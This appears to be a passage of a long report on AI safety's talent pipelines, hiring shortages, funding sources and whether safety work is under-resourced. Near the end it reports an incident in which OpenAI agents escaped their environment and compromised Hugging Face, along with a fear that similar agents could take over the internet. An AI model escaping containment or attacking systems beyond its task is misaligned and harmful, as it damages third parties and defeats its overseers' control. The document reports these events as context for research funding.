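Such low acceptance rates don't guarantee that the programmes choose well. Staff with thousands of applications can spend only a short time on each, and even the best methods of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well. Some programmes turn almost everyone away and still have empty places. *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines (+ Interactive Visual!)* warns that some rejected candidates eventually give up and take jobs in other fields because they need an income.

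People accepted to MATS spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, with funding, housing and office space. They can then apply to continue for another six to 12 months, and about 80% of recent applicants for this extension succeeded, according to MATS's *Summer 2026* page. Anthropic runs its own four-month programme, in which fellows work on projects they choose from its researchers' proposals. Applicants don't need a doctorate or any experience in machine learning. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Anthropic says that over 35% of past fellows went on to join its safety work full time.

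Together, the technical research fellowships will probably produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, according to an estimate made that April. Another 15 to 20 programmes prepare people for governance work and probably add several hundred more. Even at 40% growth, a field of 1,100 people adds about 440 posts a year, so there would be around five research graduates for every new post. The true ratio is probably lower, because McAleese's total leaves people out, some posts open up when their holders leave, and a person who completes two fellowships is counted twice. Still, many of the 2026 graduates will probably not find a safety job soon.

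### What happens to fellows afterwards

MATS (2026) reports that 80% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 now work in AI safety or security and 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. The program had 527 alumni in total by mid-2026. The 80% figure excludes people who graduated in 2025 or later, who entered a more crowded job market.

An earlier survey shows how much such figures can depend on who answers. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), by utilistrutil, reports that 72 alumni of the first four MATS programmes responded to a 2024 survey, 46% of those eligible, and that 78% of them described their work as alignment or control research. That is about 56 of the roughly 157 eligible alumni, so the true share would be 36% if none of the non-respondents did such work and 90% if all of them did. It is unlikely to be near 36%, but people with good news are more likely to answer. MATS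 surveyed alumni again in 2025, and according to the analysis of that survey, the 123 respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni.

Clay reviewed more than 600 alumni profiles from nine major fellowships by hand and also found a figure of around 80%, but gave several warnings about its reliability. Short or remote programmes probably do worse than MATS, which can choose from a very strong pool of applicants. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* adds that some programmes publish different placement figures in different places, which it attributes to updates rather than bad faith.

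Even a perfectly measured placement rate wouldn't show how many people a fellowship brought into the field, because a programme that admits one applicant in 20 will pick people who had a good chance of finding safety work anyway. Clay called this missing information "The Golden Egg" and asked others to look for it, but apparently nobody has. Fellowships could start by following up the applicants they narrowly rejected and comparing them with those they narrowly accepted. If both groups ended up in safety jobs at similar rates, the programmes would mainly be selecting people who would have entered the field anyway.

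### Too few people to supervise them

The hardest step into the field is getting a job after a fellowship. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that a shortage of senior researchers was holding back the technical organisations. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so an organisation with no supervision to spare looks for people who can work almost alone from the start, even when it has the money to hire more. The juniors it turns away don't get the experience that would make them senior, which prolongs the shortage.

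BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* similarly found that employers most wanted people who could lead work independently and who cared about AI risk. The agreement is useful, although BlueDot and MATS both train people for the field and so have some interest in finding that it needs more of them. The shortage isn't universal, since a few large organisations told MATS that they had room for new people but couldn't get internal approval for the posts.

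A bad hire takes so much supervision that employers rely heavily on the word of colleagues they trust. They give more weight to experience of working with a candidate than to an interview, a degree or even a publication. A fellowship helps because a mentor watches the fellow work for three months. But some employers told MATS that this was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them see four or five times as many people.

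AI tools may make it harder for beginners to enter the field. Employers told MATS that experienced engineers got more out of AI coding agents because they could recognize badly designed code, while juniors tended to accept code that someone later had to rewrite. The employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, but still to want people with "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions and drop poor ones. Beginners may have nowhere to develop that taste if nobody hires them, unless fellowships become long enough to replace a first job.

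Governance has a different bottleneck. Many technically strong candidates don't know how a government agency or legislature works, and MATS found that employers wanted direct experience of government. MATS interviewed fewer people in governance, so this finding is less certain. Many jobs also require living in Washington or Brussels, and some require citizenship or a security clearance.

### Managers and operations staff

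Research managers help researchers plan projects, solve problems and finish on time, so one good manager can make several researchers more productive. They are hard to find because most people who enter the field want to do research themselves. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) argues that a good research manager doesn't need to be a great researcher, and that project managers and executive coaches can do the job well. In a small set of interviews in 2026, one employer said that a manager without a research background would struggle, while another thought an experienced manager could learn enough about the field in weeks.

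Those interviews were with people at about eight organisations, mostly in field-building and governance. They also covered operations, which includes finance, recruitment, contracts and general administration. Senior operations staff seem to be particularly scarce. An organisation without a head of operations may be unable to take on more researchers, because nobody can run the recruitment or manage the larger team. Employers usually have to choose between committed people with little experience and experienced people who know nothing about AI safety. One organisation hired an experienced newcomer to the field for a senior role, and that person learned the subject in weeks and made the organisation much more efficient.

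The way the field recruits and rewards people causes part of this shortage. Fellowships select mainly for research ability, so a good administrator has no obvious programme to join. Most of the people interviewed said they usually hired operations staff through personal contacts. Technical jobs also tend to pay better. Leading an organisation is riskier than doing research in it, and often brings little extra money or status. Some researchers become managers out of duty, which fills the post but leaves the field with one fewer researcher and possibly a poor manager.

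It is unclear how bad the shortage is. One leader of a small research organisation said it was no longer among their main problems, because they had found the right person through a personal recommendation. Some accounts of open recruitment describe hundreds of applicants, almost none of them suitable, while others describe very few applicants. There is even less evidence for a shortage of founders, though 80,000 Hours says the field lacks them. Grantmakers are also scarce, which can delay funding for new organisations.

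MATS has begun to train people for some of these roles, adding a track to its autumn 2026 programme for founders and field-builders (people who bring others into the field through training, events and career advice). But expanding the training programmes takes the same kind of staff that other organisations are looking for. In August 2026, MATS advertised for a recruiting lead who would help double its team by filling more than 40 posts a year (*Recruiting Lead*, 2026).

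## Who pays for AI safety work

Private donors pay for most AI safety work outside the AI companies, and more than half of their money comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. It expects to commit over $1 billion to the field in 2026. In 2017 the whole field spent about $9 million. Much larger sums may come from shareholders in Anthropic and OpenAI, but they have promised very little of that money to safety specifically.

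### From $9 million to the FTX collapse

The $9 million figure is an estimate by the Centre for Effective Altruism, but Open Philanthropy's own total for technical safety that year was $43.2 million. A single grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit, made up $30 million of that. Timing probably explains the rest of the gap, because a funder records a grant in the year it awards the money, while the recipient may spend it over three or five years. Annual totals can therefore jump when the amount of work has hardly changed, and this affects the 2026 figures too.

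The foundation dominated the field's funding from about 2015. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Using the foundation's records, 80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. The foundation's technical safety grants peaked at about $82 million in 2021. It also paid for policy research, starting with $55 million over five years for the Georgetown centre that houses ETO. AI safety received only about 12% of what the foundation had given away by the end of 2024. The next largest regular donor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, whose Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave about $30 million in 2023.

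Open Philanthropy briefly had a rival in 2022, the FTX Future Fund, which drew on the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund began making grants that February. By August it had given AI safety about $19 million in grants with a named recipient, or about $32 million on a looser estimate. Redwood Research, a technical safety group, received $6.6 million of this in July. FTX went bankrupt in November, the fund closed, and some recipients had to return their grants.

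Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports one charity director's view that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Few AI safety organisations have had much choice of funders.

### Coefficient Giving's expansion

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone and expects the year's total to pass $1 billion.

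The foundation gives two main reasons for the increase. Its staff think AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years, so they want the work done soon. They also expect many new donors to enter the field, and want the field's organisations to be big enough to use the money well. An organisation needs time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more to it than a dollar in two years. Part of the case for the increase depends on those new donors giving as expected.

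Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution plans to combine mathematical theory with experiments and to use AI models for much of the theoretical work. The grant is nearly as much as the foundation committed to technical safety, security and field-building in all of 2024. Of the total, $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation and is, for now, Resolution's only funder.

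Other organisations have received commitments that would have been very unusual a few years ago. Redwood Research will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, will get $68 million over three years, more than double what the foundation gave it in the previous four years. These two grants add about $138 million to the foundation's commitments, but the organisations will use about $58 million a year if they both spend evenly. So the field will probably spend much less in 2026 than funders commit.

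### The main funders

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares what the main funders gave in 2025 with what they are likely to give in 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses, and Manifund, a platform for small public grants, is one of the funders listed.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
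| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10M |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | $4M |

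The rows total about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% to 54%, which looks like progress towards a field with several large funders.

Some of the other 2026 figures are shaky. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants under the programme that includes safety, and Manifund extrapolated its $250 million figure from that. Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors, has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target. Macroscopic plans to give "up to" $100 million across all its causes, including animal welfare.

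The funders are also less independent of one another than the table suggests. SFF distributed Tallinn's money until 2026, when Moskovitz joined as a second donor. He is providing $29 million of the $63 million in its main round this year. He also backs Lightcone Commons, where a panel of evaluators advises several donors on grants. Moskovitz could therefore be the source of most of the money an organisation receives from Coefficient Giving, SFF and Lightcone Commons, even though they may look like three separate sources of income.

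### Double counting and missing grants

Many AI safety funders are regranters, which means they raise money from other funders and pass it on. If Coefficient Giving gives BlueDot $1 million for small grants, and BlueDot gives $50,000 each to 20 people, both can report $1 million in grants. A table that adds the two figures shows $2 million, though only $1 million reached people doing the work.

Money can pass through several funders before it reaches a grantee. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022. When that fund closed in August 2026, it put about $2 million of its remaining money into the first round of Lightcone Commons and about $0.9 million into its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. A dollar that began with Moskovitz and Tuna could therefore appear under three names. By November 1, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had made $2.8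 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund, which had moved about $7 million in all.

Manifund says this overlap shouldn't change the overall picture much. Even deleting the rows for Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund would reduce the 2026 total by less than 4%. Double counting matters more when counting small funders or independent donors.

Missing grants are a bigger problem. Manifund checked Coefficient Giving's public database in the autumn and did not find the $160 million for Resolution, Redwood's $70 million, or a $10 million grant for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. These three grants total about $240 million, roughly as much as everything the database listed for the foundation's main AI fund in 2026, so anyone relying on the database would have missed about half the money.

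Some of these grants may appear later, since funders often publish grants months after making them and list them under the original date, but others may never appear. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund publishes no full list, so Manifund's own database, Trace, can itemise only 9% of the $47 million it estimates the fund has given. The Long-Term Future Fund does publish a list of its grants, but the list is missing about 120 grants and $5 million.

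Coefficient Giving reports $351 million in 2025 grants for technical safety, security and field-building, while Manifund puts the foundation's 2025 grants at $409 million. Manifund added up the public lists for two of the foundation's funds, one for AI and one for catastrophic risks more generally, so its figure probably includes some work outside AI safety. It also leaves out grants the foundation hasn't published.

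### Government money

Governments began paying for AI safety on a large scale in 2023. Publicly recorded programmes totalled about $340 million by mid-2026, with more than two-thirds of that coming from Britain. Of the British money, about $159 million went to the AI Security Institute and related projects, and $74 million went to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency's Safeguarded AI programme.

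American programmes are smaller. The National Science Foundation (NSF) offered $20 million for research on safe learning systems over 2023 and 2024, and the national standards agency received $10 million for its AI safety institute. The defence research agency DARPA spent another $10 million on defending AI systems against deceptive inputs. In 2026 DARPA and NSF jointly invited university teams to apply for about $1.5 million each through the AI Forge programme. Canada has put $36.5 million into its safety institute and Australia $19.7 million.

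The only spending recorded for the European Union is $9.8 million for its AI Office. That would pay the 50 people McAleese counted there for about a year, at just under $200,000 each, so it probably leaves out much of what the office costs. Spending on government staff is generally harder to find than grants, and the $340 million figure is almost certainly too low.

The claim that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023 is based on these records, and it is true of announced funding. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million (about $125 million at the time) for the taskforce that became its safety institute. That year Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety and SFF gave about $30 million.

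But a government budget, like a foundation's grant, can cover several years. If the British taskforce spread its money over two years, it spent about $62 million a year. Adding $10 million from NSF brings the government total to $72 million, slightly below the $76 million from the two private funders. So whether governments provided more than those funders in 2023 depends on whether the whole British budget counts in the year ministers announced it.

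By 2026 governments were clearly spending less than private funders. In August alone, Coefficient Giving committed more than all the recorded government programmes had provided since they began. Governments would have to spend more than five times their recorded total in a single year to match the $1.85 billion in Manifund's table. Unrecorded government spending would narrow the gap but would have to be enormous to close it. The original claim also relied on public grant records, which leave out many of the largest private grants.

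Some money in government programmes comes from private sources. Open Philanthropy paid $5 million of the NSF programme's $20 million. Backers of the British institute's Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million, include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences.

### Company money

AI companies contribute mainly by paying for their own safety teams, and outsiders can only estimate the cost. A simple method is to multiply the number of safety staff by the cost of employing each person, usually about twice their salary. An estimate from around 2023 used this method and gave $32 million a year for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

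An earlier estimate used a cost of $400,000 to $600,000 per person at the three largest companies. Applying that to the 373 safety staff in the 2026 Bloomberg count gives $150 million to $225 million a year. The true figure could be much higher, because pay has probably risen and experiments on large models use expensive computing power. It could also be lower if many of the 373 do work that a safety funder wouldn't count as safety. Either way, the companies are among the largest funders of safety work, although they choose nearly all of the work they fund themselves.

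AI companies have given far less to outside researchers. In late 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint AI Safety Fund of a little over $10 million, with help from philanthropic partners. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects, chosen from more than 100 proposals, that share about half of the money. The Forum now plans to spend the rest on narrow projects that address urgent problems, and Manifund thinks the fund is winding down.

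In 2026, Anthropic gave $40 million, four times the size of the fund, to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. In *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Canelakes (2026) classifies this as policy spending rather than charity.

Companies also give computing power. In October 2026 Nvidia committed to provide computing for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, which it values at $250 million over five years. The computing could be very useful to researchers, but it can't pay their salaries, and providing it may cost Nvidia less than $250 million.

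Investors have also put about $268 million into start-ups such as Goodfire, which works on interpretability, and Protect AI, which sells security tools. They expect a return, so this money goes to safety work that customers will pay for.

### Money that may follow the share listings

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, which made its founders and many of its staff very rich on paper. Some of the charitable sums under discussion are a hundred times Coefficient Giving's annual budget for AI safety, but they are much less certain.

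| Status | Money | Amount | Only for AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent | OpenAI Foundation grants paid out by September 2026 | nearly $200M | No |
| Committed | Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2026 | over $1B expected | Yes |
| Set aside | Shares in the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | about $74B | No |
| Pledged | 80% of the Anthropic founders' shares | about $112B | No |
| Hoped for | Extra American philanthropy from AI wealth | about $40B a year | No |

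The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is the furthest along. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2026, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Bradley Olson, 2026). The foundation's initial priorities are life sciences, "AI resilience" and civil society. AI resilience covers the safety of AI models, but also defences against biological and cyber threats and the effects of AI on young people.

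By the end of September, the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes, but by November 1 it had not published a list of its AI resilience grants. It had named the recipients of another programme in *Supporting Communities* (2026), which lists 163 community organisations that will share $50 million for local services, the arts and journalism. A first round in 2025 was the same size.

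Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into its Public Benefit Fund and may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value. The shares were worth about $74 billion on November 23. Anthropic owns the fund outright and has not said when it will start giving money away.

The fund may do little for safety research. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company will keep its safety and interpretability research in-house because that work also has commercial value. The fund is meant for purposes such as large donations to traditional charities, payments to particular groups of people, or help for workers who lose out from AI. It could still support outside safety groups, but Anthropic has not promised that it will.

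Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth about $112 billion at the listing price. In its filing with the American securities regulator, the company describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The pledges are not legally binding, and the founders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients. They also cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing.

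Money from employees may arrive sooner. About half of Anthropic's staff participate in its donation scheme, and the company adds three shares for each one given by longer-serving employees and one for each given by newer staff. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, to which the company would add another $53 billion at $95 a share. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some of the money will then go into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for distributing it.

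Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projected that AI wealth could add $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole. Stan (2026) notes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this projection assumed both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares. Much of any increase will go to causes other than AI safety. Charities working on extreme poverty and animal welfare are already preparing for it, and according to the US Treasury secretary, at least one Anthropic founder plans to donate to a government savings scheme for children.

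Even a modest share of the founders' pledges could transform the field. If the founders honour their pledges in full over 20 years, the share price holds, and they give AI safety the same 12% that Open Philanthropy did, safety would receive about $670 million a year. That is two-thirds of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. The founders might choose a much higher percentage, since they left OpenAI to start a company focused on safety. They might also decide that Anthropic's own research is a better use of the money.

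All of this funding depends on the share prices of very few companies. Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading, which cut the value of the Public Benefit Fund's stake by about $7 billion. An organisation that hires staff in expectation of such gifts would face the same difficulty as FTX's grantees if the price collapsed, even though Anthropic, unlike FTX, is not a fraud. The organisation would also depend on the success of companies whose work it may need to criticise.

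Even if the money arrives, funders may struggle to spend it well. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard." Coefficient Giving says staff time is already its main limit, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

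## Is AI safety under-resourced compared with AI development and deployment?

AI safety is probably under-resourced, though the most common comparison, between safety funding and the huge sums companies spend on building AI, is weak evidence for this. Better reasons are that AI companies would bear only part of the harm they risk causing, and that fast progress leaves little time for slow research. If those reasons are right, donations can solve only part of the problem.

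People who say AI safety is under-resourced usually give one of four arguments, and often conflate them. The spending ratio argument is that the gap between spending on safety and spending on development and deployment is too wide. The neglectedness argument is that, regardless of other AI spending, safety has received few resources, so the next dollar spent on it should do a lot of good. The market failure argument is that companies spend too little on safety because outsiders would suffer most of the harm and cautious companies risk falling behind competitors. The timing argument is that safety work takes years, and dangerous systems may arrive before anyone has finished it.

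### The spending ratio

The argument that AI safety is under-resourced assumes that safety gets far less money than development and deployment, and that a gap that large must be a mistake. The first claim is easy to support. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on data centres, chips and other capital goods in 2026. That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

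Manifund expects outside funders to give AI safety about $1.85 billion in 2026, or $1 for every $390 to $400 of the four companies' capital spending. The companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, or about $2.3 billion a day. At that rate, a year of outside safety funding equals about 19 hours of their spending. Adding roughly $150 million to $225 million for the AI companies' own safety staff brings the ratio to about $1 for every $360.

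The exact ratio means little. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and all four companies run ordinary cloud services on some of the new equipment. The safety figure includes grants that recipients will spend over several years. The comparison also leaves out much of the industry, including every Chinese firm.

A bigger difficulty is that the ratio compares safety research with the construction of data centres. Data centres are expensive, while safety research is mostly people thinking, writing code and running experiments. Safety's share is much larger in like-for-like comparisons, at about 3% of staff at four frontier AI companies and about 8% of papers at two large conferences. Olson, who made the staff comparison, wrote that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. The most useful figure would be safety's share of each company's research budget, including computing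 power, but the companies don't publish it.

The ratio has also been improving. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to safety that year, or $1 for every $1,500 the companies spent. In 2026 the foundation expects to commit over $1 billion, or about $1 for every $730. This is mildly encouraging if the need for safety work grows in proportion to AI spending.

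The second premise is harder to defend. Sprinklers and fire doors make up a small part of the cost of an office building, but that alone doesn't show that the building is unsafe. To decide whether it needs more of them, an owner would need to know how much another sprinkler would reduce the danger, which can't be worked out from the price of the rest of the building.

### Neglectedness and the value of an extra dollar

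The neglectedness argument does try to estimate what more money would achieve. It assumes that the problem is serious, that work can reduce it, and that funders take the best opportunities first, so each further dollar buys a little less than the one before. A common way to model this is to let progress grow with the logarithm of resources:

progress = k × ln(R)

R is the amount of resources the problem receives. The constant k combines the stakes (how much good solving the problem would do) with tractability (how much of the problem a given proportional increase in effort would solve). In this model, every doubling of R brings the same progress, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. An extra dollar is worth k/R, the slope of the curve at R.

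Coefficient Giving's recent growth shows how quickly that value can fall. For simplicity, the table treats the foundation as the whole field.

| Year | Commitments (R) | Value of an extra dollar if k is constant (2024 = 1) | Rise in k needed to keep the value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168M | 1.00 | none |
| 2025 | $351M | 0.48 | 2.1 times |
| 2026 | $1,000M | 0.17 | 6.0 times |

So an extra dollar in 2026 achieves about one sixth as much as it did in 2024, unless the stakes or tractability have risen. If the stakes had doubled and tractability had tripled, it would achieve as much as before.

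The result is no weaker when other funders are included. Manifund's totals rise from $566 million in 2025 to $1.85 billion in 2026, which would cut the value of an extra dollar by more than two-thirds. How progress scales with funding matters more than which funders are counted. If progress grew with the square root of funding instead of its logarithm, the rise from $168 million to $1 billion would leave an extra dollar worth 41% of its 2024 value. Nobody has measured which relationship is closer to the truth. Some projects also need a minimum size to work, and for those a larger budget may achieve more per dollar.

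There are reasons to think k has gone up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says current models offer an almost endless supply of evidence about what goes wrong. If he is right, a researcher can learn more in a year now than in 2023. The stakes of the next few years have probably risen too, since more people now expect AI to transform society within that time. A sixfold rise in k over two years is possible, but it is a lot to assume.

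AI safety could still be short of money even if an extra dollar does less good than it used to. If a dollar given in 2024 did ten times as much good as the donor's next-best option, a later dollar that did one sixth as much would still be the better choice.

Spending on data centres doesn't appear in this formula and can affect the answer only through k, for example by making powerful systems arrive sooner. Calculating a target ratio would require a second k for capabilities research. If both kinds of work had logarithmic returns and shared one budget, safety's best share would be its own k divided by the sum of the two. A split of 1 to 400 would be right if the k for capabilities research were 400 times as large, but if the two were equal, the budget should be split evenly. Disagreements about the ratio usually come from disagreements about these values.

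### Why companies may spend too little

The market failure argument has two premises. The first is that a company bears only part of the harm it risks, and the second is that competition puts companies at a disadvantage if they are more careful than their rivals. The argument therefore doesn't depend on how much anyone spends now.

Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's valuation when it went public, takes a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 trillion, but the shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is $15 billion. Removing the risk would therefore be worth up to $1 trillion to society as a whole, but only up to $15 billion to the shareholders.

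Legal liability narrows this gap for ordinary accidents. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from Amodei's November essay in which he says AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI laws should not protect them. He also says liability isn't enough by itself. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, agrees on both points. Courts cannot collect more than a company has, or compensate people killed in a catastrophe.

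The competition premise is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two companies might both prefer slowing down together to racing each other, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the industry's leaders increasingly think progress may have to slow, but that no company can risk slowing down alone.

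Competition can also reward caution to some extent, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to explain this to the companies they had turned down. After a few did, he says, those companies almost always took more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the tactic but worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to please Anthropic, which would give its competitors a false idea of what recruits want.

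This incentive is probably strongest for cheap, visible practices. It would be much weaker if a company had to hold back its best model for a year. The market failure argument is therefore strongest for safety work that protects outsiders and brings in no customers. It is weaker for work such as stopping a chatbot from insulting people, which companies already have good commercial reasons to do.

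Even if AI safety is under-resourced, it doesn't follow that donors should pay for it. Governments could instead require testing, tax risky development or make companies buy insurance. Donations to outside researchers don't change the companies' incentives, although they may fund the methods and tests that a regulator needs.

### Time that money can't buy back

The timing argument assumes that some safety work takes a fixed amount of calendar time, that dangerous systems may arrive before that time has passed, and that later funding can't make up for the delay.

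If a training method seems to make a model honest, researchers need to try it on several generations of models to learn whether it still works on more capable ones. Hiring ten times as many researchers won't make the next generation arrive sooner, and if it did, the danger from more capable models would arrive sooner too. New organisations also need time to hire and plan, however much money they have.

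In support of the second premise, Amodei argues that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors. He also cites an incident that summer in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI then paused parts of its development. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a similar, more capable group could take over the internet by infecting computers and controlling them together.

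OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote soon afterwards that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". These men know more than almost anyone about unreleased models, but they also have reasons to describe their technology as powerful. Pachocki's statement is more persuasive because he was admitting a shortcoming in his own company's work.

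The third premise is less secure, because AI might speed up safety research as well. METR, a non-profit evaluator, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Safety research would keep pace if it sped up by the same amount, but it may well gain less. A program can immediately check whether a new model scores higher on a coding test, while people still have to judge whether a supervision method would catch a model that was trying to deceive them.

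### Attempts to fix a share

Some researchers have proposed a minimum share for safety instead of waiting for better estimates. In a May 2024 paper in *Science*, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least one third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use.

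The call is for a third of research budgets, not a third of the four big companies' $720 billion in capital spending. If staff numbers are a fair guide to research budgets, the frontier AI companies would need about ten times as many safety staff as they had in early 2026 to reach that share. The call also covers ethical use, so some existing work on bias and fairness would count toward it.

One third is a political target, and the paper doesn't derive it from an estimate of what the money would achieve. In the logarithmic model, it would be the best share if k were twice as large for capabilities research as for safety. Outsiders can easily remember a simple target and hold a company to it, and if every company has to meet it, none falls behind by doing so. But a company could reach it by relabeling existing jobs as safety work.

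In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI smarter than people, and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Experiments on large models need a lot of it, so the promise was potentially worth more to the team than a large salary budget.

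OpenAI's Superalignment team never received anything close to the promised 20% of the company's computing power, according to six people familiar with its work who were interviewed for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). OpenAI gave the team a much smaller allocation, which managers reviewed every quarter, and routinely refused its requests for extra chips. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one of the six said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

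Several of the six said the problem grew worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the team's co-leader and a board member, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 in May 2024, after Sutskever and his co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company would concentrate more on testing the models it was developing than on theories about future ones.

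In 2026 The New Yorker reported that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary. Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

The wording of the promise would have made it hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company starts with 100 units, doubles its supply every year and gives the safety team five units a year, it keeps such a promise even though the team's share of its computing power falls from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth. A useful pledge would have to state the total it applies to, set a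 timetable and let an outsider check the accounts.

### Proposals to slow development instead

If safety work is short of time, slowing AI development might help more than extra money would. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that society "may need the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signers included Pachocki and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at another AI company.

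The letter's signers asked for the means to slow down but did not say when anyone should use them. Fortune (2026) called the letter "notably careful and slightly vague" and suggested that this might reflect the regulatory climate. The American government had recently used export controls to keep two of Anthropic's models off the market for several weeks, so it could already hold back individual products, but it could not set the pace for the whole industry or for other countries.

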